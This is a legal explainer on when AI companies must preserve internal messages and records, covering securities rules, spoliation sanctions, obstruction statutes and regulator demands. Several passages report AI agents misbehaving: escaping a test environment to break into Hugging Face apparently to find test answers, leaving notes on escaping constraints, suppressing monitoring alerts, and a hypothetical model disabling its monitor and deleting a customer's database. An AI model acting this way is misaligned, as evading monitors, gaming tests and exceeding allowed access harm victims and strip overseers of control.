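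Anthropic submitted its early drafts confidentially, and all seven versions are now on the SEC's public database. The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) compares them and finds that the first draft omitted the founders' controlling share. The company also dropped a claim about the "fastest enterprise adoption of any technology in history" during revisions. Anyone can also compare the drafts to see how the company's wording on safety changed. OpenAI's confidential draft will become public only if it goes ahead with a listing.

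Rule 17a-4 does bind the broker-dealers that Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley used to run the offering. If an Anthropic executive texted a Goldman banker about how to describe a dangerous model in the prospectus, Goldman would have to keep the text for three years. The rule would not cover Anthropic's internal discussion of what to tell the banker.

Listing also gives directors a new reason to keep evidence. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue a company's directors and underwriters if the registration statement contained a material misstatement or a misleading omission. The directors and underwriters can defend themselves by proving they investigated with reasonable care. Meson argues in the CLS Blue Sky Blog post that the underwriters' defence depends on the documented record of their investigation. If the prospectus describes how Anthropic used to decide on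 releases, documents from those years may be the best proof that the description was accurate, though no securities rule required the company to keep them.

### What still reaches unlisted companies

Federal securities fraud law covers private share sales as well as public ones. Rule 10b-5 prohibits material misstatements and misleading half-truths made knowingly or recklessly in connection with buying or selling any security. In its 2025 financial year, the SEC charged the founder of Nate, an unlisted AI company, with raising more than $42 million by making false claims about the company's use of AI. False safety claims to investors could also be fraud. If Larkfield told venture funds that it never released a model that could evade monitoring, the safety team's memo would be strong evidence against it.

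The rule doesn't require Larkfield to write or keep such a memo, but it gives the SEC a reason to ask for it. Once the SEC opens a formal investigation, its staff can subpoena any correspondence, memos or other records they consider relevant, from listed and unlisted companies. If a company refuses, the SEC has to ask a federal court to enforce the subpoena.

In November 2023 OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with the directors. He returned within days. In February 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that the SEC was investigating whether OpenAI had misled its investors. According to the report, the SEC had subpoenaed the company in December, was examining Altman's internal communications and had sought records from current and former directors. SEC officials had also asked some senior people at OpenAI to preserve internal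 documents.

The inquiry shows how a boardroom dispute at an unlisted company can become a securities matter. The directors complained about what Altman had told them, but the SEC could investigate because investors had bought into the company and might have relied on the same statements. Investigators could obtain only the records people had kept, and the SEC doesn't usually publish what it collects. No charges appear to have followed.

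Employees may be the SEC's other source of information. Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to impede a person from contacting the SEC about a possible securities violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. Its wording is "no person", so it covers unlisted companies. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy and technology company, $225,000 because its separation agreements made departing employees waive whistleblower awards. Those awards are worth 10% to 30% of the penalties collected in a large case, so waiving them removes much of the incentive to report.

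In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI's staff agreements. They alleged that the agreements required employees to waive whistleblower awards and to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities. OpenAI said its policies protected employees' right to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure papers. The SEC doesn't appear to have announced any action over the agreements.

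Rule 21F-17 protects only communication with the SEC about possible securities violations. Larkfield's head of safety testing could tell the SEC that managers had assured investors the monitoring tool worked when she had written in a memo that it didn't. If her only concern was that the model was dangerous, and nobody had misled investors, she would have no securities violation to report. The rule also wouldn't protect her if she took the memo to a newspaper, and it doesn't require Larkfield to keep the memo.

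## When must a company stop deleting messages?

Once a company reasonably expects a lawsuit, it has a duty to preserve evidence and must stop deleting relevant messages, including Signal messages on a director's own phone. Securities rules alone don't prohibit AI companies from letting their chats disappear.

Judges developed the duty, and outside criminal law they enforce it only within lawsuits. No regulator checks whether a company has turned off its message-deletion timers. California's Supreme Court held in 1998 that people generally can't sue an opponent separately for destroying evidence. If nobody sues Larkfield over its model, the company probably won't face a penalty for losing the Signal thread.

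### What starts the duty

The duty to preserve messages begins when a company expects litigation, or when a reasonable company in its position would have expected it. Laster (2024), in *Opinion Imposing Sanctions for Failure to Preserve Electronically Stored Information*, a Delaware Court of Chancery ruling in *Goldstein v. Denner*, explained that the test depends on "the prospect of litigation, not the specific case or claims" that someone later files. The duty can therefore begin before a company knows who will sue it or on what legal theory.

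A letter threatening to sue or a request to preserve evidence is enough to trigger the duty to stop deleting messages. If a company's own lawyers send out a legal hold, judges treat this as strong evidence that the company expected a suit. But lawyers can't postpone the duty by delaying the hold, as executives at World Wrestling Entertainment (WWE) learned in a 2026 case.

Vince McMahon, WWE's controlling stockholder, stepped down in July 2022 over allegations of sexual misconduct. Within weeks he was discussing a sale of the company with an old friend who ran a potential buyer. WWE's lawyers sent a hold notice about the sale in January 2023, but *Memorandum Opinion Imposing Sanctions for Spoliation* (Laster, 2026) found that the duty to keep messages about the sale had begun by 31 August 2022, because stockholders challenge mergers so often that sophisticated parties expect a challenge.

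A federal appeals court took a similarly broad view in 2011 in litigation involving Rambus, a chip designer. Rambus staff had held "shred days" while the company planned patent suits against manufacturers. The court held that a lawsuit can be foreseeable even if several things still have to happen before anyone files it.

A duty to preserve evidence that arises in one dispute can also apply in a later one. Laster cites a suit over alleged police summons quotas in New York. The city already had to keep evidence about quotas because they were at issue in an earlier stop-and-frisk case. He also cites a ruling in the copyright litigation over Napster, the file-sharing service. A venture capital firm that had invested in Napster had to keep preserving documents after a court dismissed the first suit against it, because it had good reason to expect another.

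Larkfield's duty to preserve messages began no later than the letter from the customer's lawyer, which came nineteen days after the board meeting. The Signal messages were already gone by then, so if the duty began with the letter, Larkfield did not breach it by deleting them. The customer would argue that the duty began earlier, when it emailed Larkfield to complain that the agent had deleted part of its database. Larkfield would reply that customers complain constantly and few of them sue. The customer's argument would be much stronger if Larkfield had responded to the email by consulting a litigator or notifying its insurer.

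### What a legal hold has to do

A company under the duty has to keep what it knows, or ought to know, is relevant to the dispute, including what the other side is likely to ask for. It doesn't have to keep "every shred of paper", as judges often put it. The duty covers the people at the centre of events, and often their assistants.

The duty also covers future messages. Both hold notices in the WWE case told recipients to keep relevant documents they created in future. If Larkfield's directors kept discussing the damaged database on Signal with messages set to disappear after a week, they would breach the duty every time a message expired. They could still talk by phone, since nobody has to record a call.

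According to Laster, the company must also make sure that recipients understand and follow the notice, and must suspend any routine deletion. Individuals must turn off automatic deletion on their own devices and back up a phone before replacing it, and not knowing about the settings is no excuse.

Signal keeps messages indefinitely by default, but any participant can set a timer that deletes them for everyone in the chat. One Larkfield director could therefore erase messages from the phones of three colleagues who were trying to preserve them. A careful general counsel would have someone check the settings on each phone and copy its contents. She would also write to the notetaking vendor, which holds the only transcript of the board meeting, and ask it to keep the transcript.

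### Rule 37(e), step by step

The current version of Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure has governed the loss of electronic evidence in federal court since 2015. A judge applying it works through five questions.

1. Did the company have a duty to preserve the messages when it lost them? If they vanished before the duty began, the rule doesn't apply.
2. Did the company lose them because it failed to take reasonable steps? Judges don't expect perfection, and they expect less of an individual with no experience of lawsuits than of a large company.
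3. Can anyone restore or replace them? If another participant still has the thread, the loss may do no harm.
4. Did the loss damage the other side's case? Lawyers call this prejudice. If it did, the judge may order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice", such as payment of legal costs or permission to tell the jury about the deletion.
5. Did the company intend to deprive the other side of the messages? Only then may the judge presume that they were unfavourable, tell the jury that it may or must presume so, dismiss the case or enter judgment against the company.

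Prejudice and intent are separate questions. A careless company can ruin an opponent's case and still avoid the severe sanctions, because even gross negligence doesn't amount to intent. When a judge finds intent, some federal courts don't require a separate finding of prejudice, as OpenAI (2026) pointed out in a brief accusing xAI of destroying messages.

Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears most oversight claims, has its own version of the rule with a lower threshold. A judge may presume that lost messages were unfavorable to the party that lost them if that party acted recklessly. To show prejudice, the plaintiff only has to explain plausibly why the messages could have mattered. The party that lost them must then prove that they didn't matter.

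Suppose the customer sues Larkfield in federal court and persuades the judge that its first email started the duty to preserve messages. The Signal messages are gone from every phone, including the chief executive's remark that a red slide would have frightened people, which would have been powerful evidence. The judge could find prejudice, but intent would be hard to prove if the directors had set their one-week timer out of habit, long before anyone complained. If a Larkfield stockholder brought an oversight claim in Delaware over the same messages, she would need to show only that leaving the timer on was reckless.

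### Google, WeRide and Noland

Google's internal chat tool deleted one-to-one messages after 24 hours unless an employee turned history on. Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, sued Google in August 2020 over its app store. Google told employees under a legal hold to save relevant chats but left the 24-hour default in place, so each employee had to decide which chats were relevant. In March 2023 Judge James Donato in San Francisco found that Google had failed to take reasonable steps to preserve the chats and had intended to keep them from its opponents. He ordered Google to pay legal costs. At the trial that December, he told the jury that it could infer that the missing chats would have hurt Google. The jury found for Epic.

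The US Justice Department complained about the same practice in its case over Google's search engine. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly, but he imposed no sanction for the lost chats because presuming they were unfavorable to Google wouldn't have changed his conclusions on liability. He warned that a company that leaves employees to identify and save evidence does so at its own peril. In April 2025 a federal judge in Virginia, ruling against Google over advertising technology, also saw no need for a sanction because the surviving evidence was enough to find Google liable.

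The results differ partly because Donato had a jury, which needed to know how to treat a gap in the evidence, while Mehta decided the facts himself and already had plenty of evidence. The deleted chats hurt Google most where the outcome was still in doubt. The outcome of a dispute over what a board knew about a model could easily be in doubt too, because so few other records might exist.

In *WeRide v. Kun Huang* (2020), WeRide, a self-driving car start-up, accused its former chief executive and a former colleague of taking trade secrets to a rival start-up, AllRide. A federal court in California ordered AllRide not to destroy evidence, but AllRide left its email server set to delete messages after ninety days and kept wiping departing employees' laptops. It also moved staff to DingTalk, a chat app with disappearing messages, and its chief executive told them they had better use it. The judge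 struck out AllRide's defence, so WeRide won on liability without a trial.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, won a milder sanction in *FTC v. Noland* (2021). In May 2019, before the FTC had contacted him, James Noland found out that it was investigating his business, which it regarded as a pyramid scheme. Within a day, he and his colleagues had started using Signal with automatic deletion. They removed the app from their phones shortly before a court-ordered examination. The judge presumed that the lost messages were unfavourable to them.

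Noland had a duty to preserve messages as soon as he learned of the investigation, months before the FTC sued. The timing of the switch to Signal was the best evidence of his intent. An AI company whose staff had used Signal for years would look less suspicious, even if its messages were deleted just as completely.

### Directors' own phones

Alexander Denner, the defendant in *Goldstein*, ran a hedge fund called Sarissa and sat on the board of Bioverativ, a biotechnology company. In May 2017 the drug maker Sanofi told him it might buy Bioverativ at $90 a share, well above the market price. Within days his fund spent $56.3 million on Bioverativ stock. Sanofi bought the company the following year, and a stockholder sued, alleging in substance that Denner had traded on inside information.

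Denner received three legal holds, from Bioverativ, Sanofi and his own fund, all of which covered texts on personal phones, but he did nothing in response. His texts from before October 2021 disappeared, which he blamed on an upgrade to a new iPhone. The fund's general counsel also lost texts and said he had dropped his phone in his swimming pool. Laster found both explanations hard to believe, since neither man seemed to have lost anything except texts. The head trader's phone was set to delete texts after thirty days, and he never changed the setting.

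For years, the fund's lawyers cited its policy against texting about business as a reason not to copy anyone's phone. But two other Bioverativ directors had kept forty-five of Denner's texts, including some he sent during board meetings to complain that management opposed the sale. Those texts undermined the claim that he didn't text about business, and Laster then had to decide what to do about the texts nobody had kept.

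The judge presumed that the fund had bought its shares because of Sanofi's secret approach, and that the purchases had caused the sale process to fall outside the range of reasonableness. The defendants could rebut these presumptions at trial only with clear and convincing evidence, and they had to pay the plaintiff's costs of pursuing the missing texts.

Courts have continued to reject reliance on company policy. American Inns of Court's *A Cautionary Tale About Deleting Text Messages* describes *Infab v. Cusick*, a 2025 Delaware case in which the court found a company's texting policy and its people's assurances that they had complied both insufficient. A rule against discussing model safety on Signal would protect an AI company only if somebody checked that people were following it.

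Companies have less control over directors than over employees. Laster treats business texts on an employee's personal phone as within the company's control, so the company has to preserve them, but outside directors aren't employees. Denner was a defendant himself, so he had to preserve the messages on his own phone whether or not Bioverativ could make him do it. If the customer sued only Larkfield, the company might argue that it had no right to demand a director's phone. Federal courts disagree on whether a company controls only material it has a legal right to obtain, or also material it could get in practice by asking. Larkfield would still be wise to send its directors the hold.

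The WWE executives went further than Denner by shortening their timers after receiving a hold. WWE sent its first hold notice, about the allegations against McMahon, on 21 June 2022. On 5 August the US Department of Justice asked the company for information, and the same day its president, Nick Khan, set messages in a Signal chat with McMahon to delete after an hour. Others made similar changes around key dates in the sale. The messages could not be recovered, but a forensic examination of McMahon's phone and iPad showed who had been in each chat and whether anyone had changed the timer.

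The executives argued that the first hold covered only the misconduct allegations. Laster replied that the same messages could easily have concerned both the allegations and the sale, since McMahon's friend had offered help with the federal investigation as part of a deal. According to A&O Shearman's *Court Of Chancery Imposes Sanctions For Spoliation Of Signal Messages* (2026), Laster presumed, among other things, that McMahon had decided to pursue the deal before the company began its formal review. The defendants could again rebut the presumption only with clear and convincing evidence. Bloomberg Government's *McMahon, WWE Head Off UFC Merger Suit* (2026) reported that they settled the day before trial.

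### Is a fear of harm enough?

People at AI companies often write that a model could do serious damage. Such a message triggers the duty to preserve records only if it makes a lawsuit foreseeable, which is different from making harm foreseeable.

In 2023, a California appeal court held that the duty to preserve evidence begins when litigation is probable and likely to arise from an incident or dispute, not when it is a mere possibility. In that case, a student had allegedly been sexually assaulted in a school bathroom, and the Victor Valley school district's system recorded over the camera footage after two weeks. The district should have expected a suit after an alleged assault, so California's protection for routine, good-faith deletion didn't cover it.

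On that test, a general fear isn't enough. The Larkfield safety team's memo warned of a defect, reporting that the model had disabled its monitor in 4% of test runs, but at that point it described no injured person and no dispute over the monitor. If any prediction of harm triggered the duty, frontier developers would have to keep almost everything forever, because they routinely publish such predictions. Courts have consistently said that companies needn't do that.

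A better argument for an early trigger comes from the merger cases. If stockholders sue over mergers so often that a sophisticated party should expect a suit, a company that is repeatedly sued over its models should expect more suits of the same kind. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reported that at least eight states were already suing OpenAI over harm that they attribute to its chatbot. An OpenAI manager who received a memo in late 2026 warning that a new version of the chatbot encouraged self-harm would struggle to claim that litigation was a remote possibility.

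That argument works for harms that have already led to lawsuits. It is much weaker for a memo warning that a model might help someone design a pathogen, or might escape its developers' control in a new way. The harm could be far worse, but there is no victim yet and nobody has brought a similar case. The duty to preserve therefore gives the least protection to records of the most novel and extreme risks. It probably doesn't apply to a board's first discussion of such a risk unless someone at the company also discusses who might sue.

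### The Hugging Face dates

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability. About 700 agents took part over two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face thinks they were looking for the answers to the test. No court has ruled on when OpenAI had to start preserving records, so the discussion below of when the duty began is inference, better supported for some dates than for others.

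The case for a preservation duty before July is weak. OpenAI had warned publicly about AI-powered cyberattacks for years, but a general warning doesn't identify a dispute. A June incident may be an exception. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that California alleges OpenAI's models took non-public data from Australian government websites that month. If OpenAI staff knew about it at the time, they had reason to expect a claim. A judge would probably disregard any signs they missed, since courts look at the facts from the position of the party that holds the evidence.

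Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier had also already sued OpenAI over safety in June, alleging that it had disregarded repeated warnings from experts inside and outside the company. The suit concerned ChatGPT's effect on its users, so OpenAI would have had to keep internal warnings on that subject, but probably not a chat about the security of a test environment. A message that discussed both would be covered, as with the WWE executives' messages.

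The duty most plausibly began when OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible for the intrusion at Hugging Face, because a company whose systems have been breached has an obvious claim against whoever did it, and its customers may too. OpenAI realised this no later than 21 July, when it announced the incident. KQED reported that Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI's realisation.

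OpenAI almost certainly had a duty to preserve records by 3 August, when fifteen state attorneys general, led by Iowa's, wrote to Sam Altman asking the company to keep everything potentially relevant. The letter, published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), lists eleven categories of material and warns of sanctions for spoliation. One category covers any "concerns, complaints, or recommendations" about additional safeguards for model testing, which would include staff arguments from long before the attack. The letter could not compel OpenAI by itself, but it made litigation plainly foreseeable. California didn't sign it, but the letter should still count in California's case because the duty depends on the prospect of litigation, not on who the plaintiff is.

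The difference between 21 July and 3 August could decide whether a message survived. Suppose, for illustration, that an OpenAI researcher had told a colleague on 1 July that the test environment was easy to escape.

| Chat deletes after | Message disappears | If the duty began on 21 July | If the duty began on 3 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 8 July | Lawful loss | Lawful loss |
| 30 days | 31 July | OpenAI had to save it | Lawful loss |
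| 90 days | 29 September | OpenAI had to save it | OpenAI had to save it |

A one-week timer would have erased the message before OpenAI knew that anything had gone wrong, and the civil duty to preserve could not have prevented that.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reported on the incident in August. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena on 24 August, and OpenAI published its own report two days later. The August letter also covers the drafts and notes behind OpenAI's report, because one of the letter's categories is material on any internal investigation. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served a subpoena on 30 September and sued on 16 November.

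OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). That makes it harder for the company, and perhaps its competitors, to say they couldn't foresee a suit over the next escape. A 2027 board discussion of whether a test environment is secure enough may still be too general to trigger the duty to preserve messages, but a discussion of an agent that has already escaped would be specific enough.

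### The internal records in California's complaint

Bonta's suit is in state court, so a judge would apply California's rules on lost evidence instead of Federal Rule 37(e). The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls, so Bonta can seek papers from both, including those of the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee.

In the opening of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies as it went ahead with testing, and that it "thwarted" his investigation. By his account, OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. It also told his office that it had lost control of agents more than eighty times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

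Bonta's complaints are about producing records, so they don't settle whether OpenAI preserved its internal discussions. The count of more than eighty suggests that someone at the company kept a log or could reconstruct one. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to address the problem and would keep sharing information with Bonta's office. Now that Bonta has sued, he can demand internal documents through the court, and a judge can penalise OpenAI if it destroyed any after the duty to preserve them began.

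Earlier spoliation cases never had to consider some of these kinds of evidence. In August, the attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve notes that an agent had apparently left for future versions of itself, including instructions for escaping the company's constraints. In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, the Associated Press reported. An agent could therefore destroy evidence about its own conduct, or prevent that evidence from being created, without any employee intending it.

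Rule 37(e) doesn't mention logs lost because a company's own AI agents tampered with them, but the official notes to the rule discuss a similar case, in which a party loses data to events outside its control, such as a flood or malicious software. Under the notes, a court may ask how well the party knew of the risk and guarded against it. A company that knows its agents can tamper with monitoring logs would find it hard to call the loss of those logs an accident. To show it had taken reasonable steps, it would probably need to store them where the agents can't reach them.

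## When is deleting records a crime, and what do investigators expect?

Judges penalise a company for lost messages only if somebody has sued it. Federal prosecutors can charge a person for destroying records even if there is no lawsuit, but they have to prove intent. A Larkfield director who leaves Signal set to delete messages after a week out of habit almost certainly commits no crime. If she turns that setting on because she thinks a federal agency may start asking about the model, she risks up to twenty years in prison, even if it never does.

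### Destroying records to obstruct a federal agency

The broadest offence is section 1519 of the federal criminal code, which Congress added in July 2002 as part of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Most of that Act concerns listed companies, but section 1519 applies to "whoever" commits the offence, which in federal statutes includes companies, partnerships and associations as well as people. It therefore covers Larkfield, the OpenAI Foundation and their employees. A company is generally guilty if an employee commits the offence on the job and at least partly for the company's benefit.

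Judges in California and other western states can use the model jury instruction in the Ninth Circuit's *19.4 Obstruction of Justice*, which has two elements:

1. The defendant knowingly altered, destroyed, concealed or falsified a record, document or tangible object.
2. The defendant did so in order to hinder or sway an "actual or contemplated investigation" into something over which a federal department or agency has authority.

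The statute's text in FindLaw's *18 U.S.C. § 1519* also covers false entries, and it protects the "proper administration of any matter" as well as investigations. Deleting records to obstruct an FTC study could therefore be a crime even if the FTC suspected nobody of breaking the law.

Section 1519 doesn't require a pending case, because the deletion need only be "in relation to or contemplation of" the federal matter. In *United States v. Gray* (2011), a federal appeals court held that an investigation doesn't have to exist or even be likely. It upheld the convictions of guards at a privately run detention centre in New York who had falsified reports about their use of force on a detainee.

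Whether deleting records is a crime depends on the person's own purpose, while the civil duty to preserve evidence depends on whether a reasonable company would have expected litigation. A careless board can therefore breach the civil duty without committing a crime, and a director who deletes records to obstruct a possible investigation can commit the crime before the civil duty begins.

In *United States of America v. David Cruz* (2025), the Justice Department charged an employee of a military maintenance contractor under section 1519 with deleting text messages. In June 2021, the contractor received a grand jury subpoena about bid rigging and sent Cruz a legal hold the same day. Prosecutors allege that he later deleted texts in which he had asked a subcontractor to find extra quotes. They say he didn't know that the subcontractors were rigging the bids, so if the allegations are true,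 his only crime was deleting the texts.

Section 1519 covers only federal matters and bankruptcy cases. California's suit against OpenAI and the state attorneys general's August letter are state matters, so deleting a message solely to obstruct them would normally fall outside it. California makes it a crime, but only a misdemeanour, to destroy evidence that a person knows is about to be produced in an inquiry.

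### Destroying records to keep them out of a proceeding

Section 1512(c) makes it a crime to "corruptly" alter, destroy, mutilate or conceal a record to keep it out of an "official proceeding" (GovInfo, 2022). This can include a private dispute that reaches a federal court. "Corruptly" roughly means knowing that the act is wrongful. The maximum sentence is twenty years.

Official proceedings include federal court cases (including civil suits), grand jury investigations, congressional hearings and federal agency proceedings. Jon Burge, a former Chicago police commander, went to prison partly for lying in written answers in a federal civil case. A federal suit by Larkfield's customer would qualify, but a stockholder's oversight claim in Delaware's Court of Chancery would not.

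The proceeding doesn't have to be pending, but prosecutors need a closer link to it than section 1519 requires. Section 1512(c)(2) covers people who obstruct a proceeding in some other way. Under that section, the commentary in the Ninth Circuit's *19.5 Obstruction of Justice* explains, the defendant's conduct must relate to a specific proceeding that was pending or that he could reasonably foresee. Courts would probably require a similar link when someone deletes messages. In 2013 the Ninth Circuit held that an FBI investigation isn't an official proceeding, so an agency's early, informal questions may not be one either.

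In *Fischer v. United States* (2024), which arose from the 2021 Capitol riot, the Supreme Court limited section 1512(c)(2) to interference with evidence, such as records and testimony, so the ruling does not help a company that deletes its chats.

### Andersen's shredding and Yates's fish

Arthur Andersen, a partnership with no listed shares, audited the energy company Enron. In late 2001, as the SEC began asking about Enron's accounts, Andersen managers reminded staff to follow the firm's document retention policy, and employees shredded papers until a subpoena arrived. A jury convicted the firm under a neighbouring part of section 1512 that forbids corruptly persuading others to withhold or destroy documents.

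In *Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States* (2005), the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the accounting firm's conviction, though the firm had nearly ceased to exist by then. The jury instructions had let jurors convict without finding that the managers knew they were doing wrong or had any particular proceeding in mind. The Court also accepted that companies commonly adopt retention policies partly to keep information from the government, and that managers may ordinarily tell staff to follow them.

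A frontier developer can therefore delete its chats every thirty days, even if its lawyers know that some of them would look bad to a regulator. *Andersen* is a much weaker defense for a manager who reminds staff of the policy because the FTC seems interested. Congress wrote section 1519 after Arthur Andersen's shredding and left out the word "corruptly", and the *Gray* court refused to apply *Andersen*'s requirement of a particular proceeding to that section.

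John Yates, a commercial fisherman, had his crew throw undersized grouper overboard after a federal officer had measured them. In *Yates v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that a fish isn't a "tangible object" under section 1519, because the term covers only objects used to record or preserve information. Chat messages are plainly records, and phones and servers exist to store information. It is less clear whether a company destroys a record if it deletes a dangerous model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, because the file holds information but nobody made it to document anything.

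The table applies these rules to Larkfield. In every row except the first, the person wants to keep the material from the FTC or the customer.

| What someone at Larkfield does | Section 1519 | Section 1512(c) |
|---|---|---|
| Lets messages expire on a timer set months earlier, with no inquiry in mind | No crime | No crime |
| Shortens the timer after hearing that the FTC may ask about the agent | Probably a crime | Unclear, because informal questions may not be an official proceeding |
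| Deletes the red slide after the customer's lawyer threatens to sue | Probably no crime, because no federal agency is involved | Probably a crime if he expected a federal lawsuit |
| Rewrites the draft minutes after an FTC demand to hide that the board saw the test results | Probably a crime | Probably a crime if the FTC's investigation counts as an official proceeding |

### Cruise's incomplete report

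Cruise was General Motors' self-driving car unit (Claims Journal, 2024). Its shares were not publicly traded, though its parent's were. It admitted to a criminal charge over what it left out of a safety report, so its case is a useful precedent for AI developers that report to a federal agency.

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car ran over her and stopped. It did not detect her underneath, so it pulled over and dragged her more than 20 feet.

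The next morning, Cruise employees briefed the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, by video call. According to the Justice Department's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, they didn't mention the dragging. They tried to show a video of it, but that part failed to play. That afternoon, Cruise left the dragging out of a mandatory report that had to describe events before, during and after the crash. It sent NHTSA the full video the same day but never corrected the report, even when it filed another report ten days after the crash.

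In November 2024 Cruise admitted to providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence NHTSA's investigation, an offence that matches section 1519's wording. Prosecutors charged the company over its report, not the crash itself. The report was inaccurate even though NHTSA already had the video.

The evidence of intent was mixed. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which interviewed 88 people and reviewed more than 200,000 documents. According to Cruise's summary, the firm found that the evidence didn't establish an intent to mislead regulators in the spoken briefings. But the firm's report criticised a "passive, nontransparent approach" to disclosure, in a passage quoted by Fortune (2024), and described a company fixated on blaming the other driver. Cruise's later admission concerned its written report to regulators, and no jury tested that admission.

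The version of the report that Cruise filed with a California regulator reconstructs leadership meetings and Slack messages hour by hour. If those messages had been automatically deleted, investigators would have relied largely on people's memories, and Cruise would have found it harder to show that the briefings weren't deliberate lies.

Cruise paid $500,000, the usual maximum fine for an organisation convicted of a felony unless prosecutors can prove a large enough gain or loss. It signed a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors file a charge but don't pursue it if the company meets the terms. For three years Cruise had to cooperate with government investigations, run a safety compliance programme and report on it each year to the US Attorney's Office. Prosecutors gave it credit for publishing Quinn Emanuel's findings, sharing some privileged documents and parting with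 the employees responsible.

Under a civil consent order with NHTSA, the company also had to attend quarterly meetings about its operations. A California regulator fined it $112,500, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*.

Larkfield's two-page minutes also omit a lot, but no rule requires minutes to record who argued what, so the omission doesn't make them false. The risk would be much greater if Larkfield gave a federal agency a summary of its model's tests and deliberately left out the 4% of runs in which the agent disabled its monitor.

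### Guidance that only affects leniency

The Justice Department also tells companies how it would like them to handle messages. This guidance isn't law, so ignoring it isn't a crime, but prosecutors consider it when deciding how severely to treat a company that has committed some other crime.

The department once suggested that companies wanting leniency should ban ephemeral messaging. It later dropped the idea and asked for "appropriate guidance and controls" instead, according to Mondaq's *Considerations for Addressing DOJ's Corporate Compliance Guidance on Mobile Devices*. The Justice Department's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) tells prosecutors to ask a company:

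- which messaging apps its staff use for business, and what deletion settings each one offers;
- why it permits those apps and settings;
- how it preserves data when someone replaces a phone;
- whether it can review business messages on employees' own devices;
- whether it has disciplined anyone for breaking the rules.

Larkfield would have poor answers to most of these. Nobody approved the directors' Signal group, and the company can't review it.

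The 2024 guidance remains in use. The Justice Department's *Corporate Enforcement* page lists it beside a policy, issued on 10 March 2026, on leniency for companies that report their own crimes. The March policy replaced the separate policies of individual divisions and US attorneys' offices. According to the department's *Voluntary Self Disclosure and Monitor Selection Policies* page, updated in July, prosecutors will decline to charge a company that reports its misconduct, cooperates fully and fixes the problem, unless there are aggravating circumstances. A company that cooperates and fixes the problem but narrowly misses that standard can expect a fine 50% to 75% below the bottom of the sentencing range.

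LexBlog notes that fixing the problem includes keeping business records and addressing the use of ephemeral messaging. Paul Weiss' *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* describes these standards as unchanged from 2025. Adamson (2026), in *Department Of Justice Issues First Department-Wide Corporate Criminal Enforcement And Voluntary Self-Disclosure*, notes that the new policy doesn't mention deferred prosecution agreements, so it is uncertain whether a company in Cruise's position would be offered the same deal today.

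The Justice Department's Antitrust Division has its own compliance guidance, which it updated in November 2024 to cover ephemeral messaging and address how the guidance applies to civil investigations, according to Baker McKenzie's *DOJ Antitrust Division Updates Guidance Regarding Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024).

This gives a company little reason to keep records of its safety debates unless it fears prosecution. Releasing a risky model isn't generally a federal crime. If Larkfield's directors argue on Signal and nobody commits fraud, lies to an agency or destroys evidence, the company faces no charge and has no use for prosecutors' leniency.

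### When the FTC sends a demand

The company's position changes once an agency writes to it. On 26 January 2024 the Justice Department and the FTC announced that they were adding ephemeral messaging and collaboration tools to the standard wording of their preservation letters, requests for voluntary access, compulsory demands and "second requests", which are demands for more information about a proposed merger (Covington, *Antitrust Agencies Clarify Their Position on Companies' Preservation Obligations*, 2024). The Justice Department named Slack, Microsoft Teams and Signal as examples. An official warned that failing to produce such messages "may result in obstruction of justice charges."

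The announcement created no new duties, and the agencies presented it as a reminder of existing ones. It therefore matters little that the Justice Department has since archived the page, and neither agency appears to have withdrawn the wording. A preservation letter is only a request, but deleting messages after receiving one risks civil sanctions and may be evidence of criminal intent. A subpoena or compulsory demand is legally binding, though a company can challenge it.

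The FTC has used compulsory demands on AI companies that were not publicly traded at the time. In July 2023 the Washington Post published a twenty-page civil investigative demand, an order to hand over documents and answer questions, that the FTC had sent to OpenAI. Among other things, the FTC asked how OpenAI assessed risk before releasing a new model. The FTC doesn't appear to have announced an outcome.

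A company can ask the FTC to narrow or withdraw such a demand, and the FTC has to go to a federal court to enforce it. Neither step lets the company delete anything in the meantime. The FTC's standard instructions tell recipients to suspend routine destruction of anything relevant, including material they consider privileged. The instructions cite section 1519, as well as section 1505, which makes it a crime to corruptly obstruct a pending agency proceeding.

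The FTC can also order companies to answer questions for a study, without accusing anyone of wrongdoing. In January 2024 it sent such orders about AI investments and partnerships to OpenAI, Anthropic and three larger companies. In September 2025 it sent orders about companion chatbots to seven companies, including OpenAI and xAI. It asked how they tested for harm to children and teenagers before and after release.

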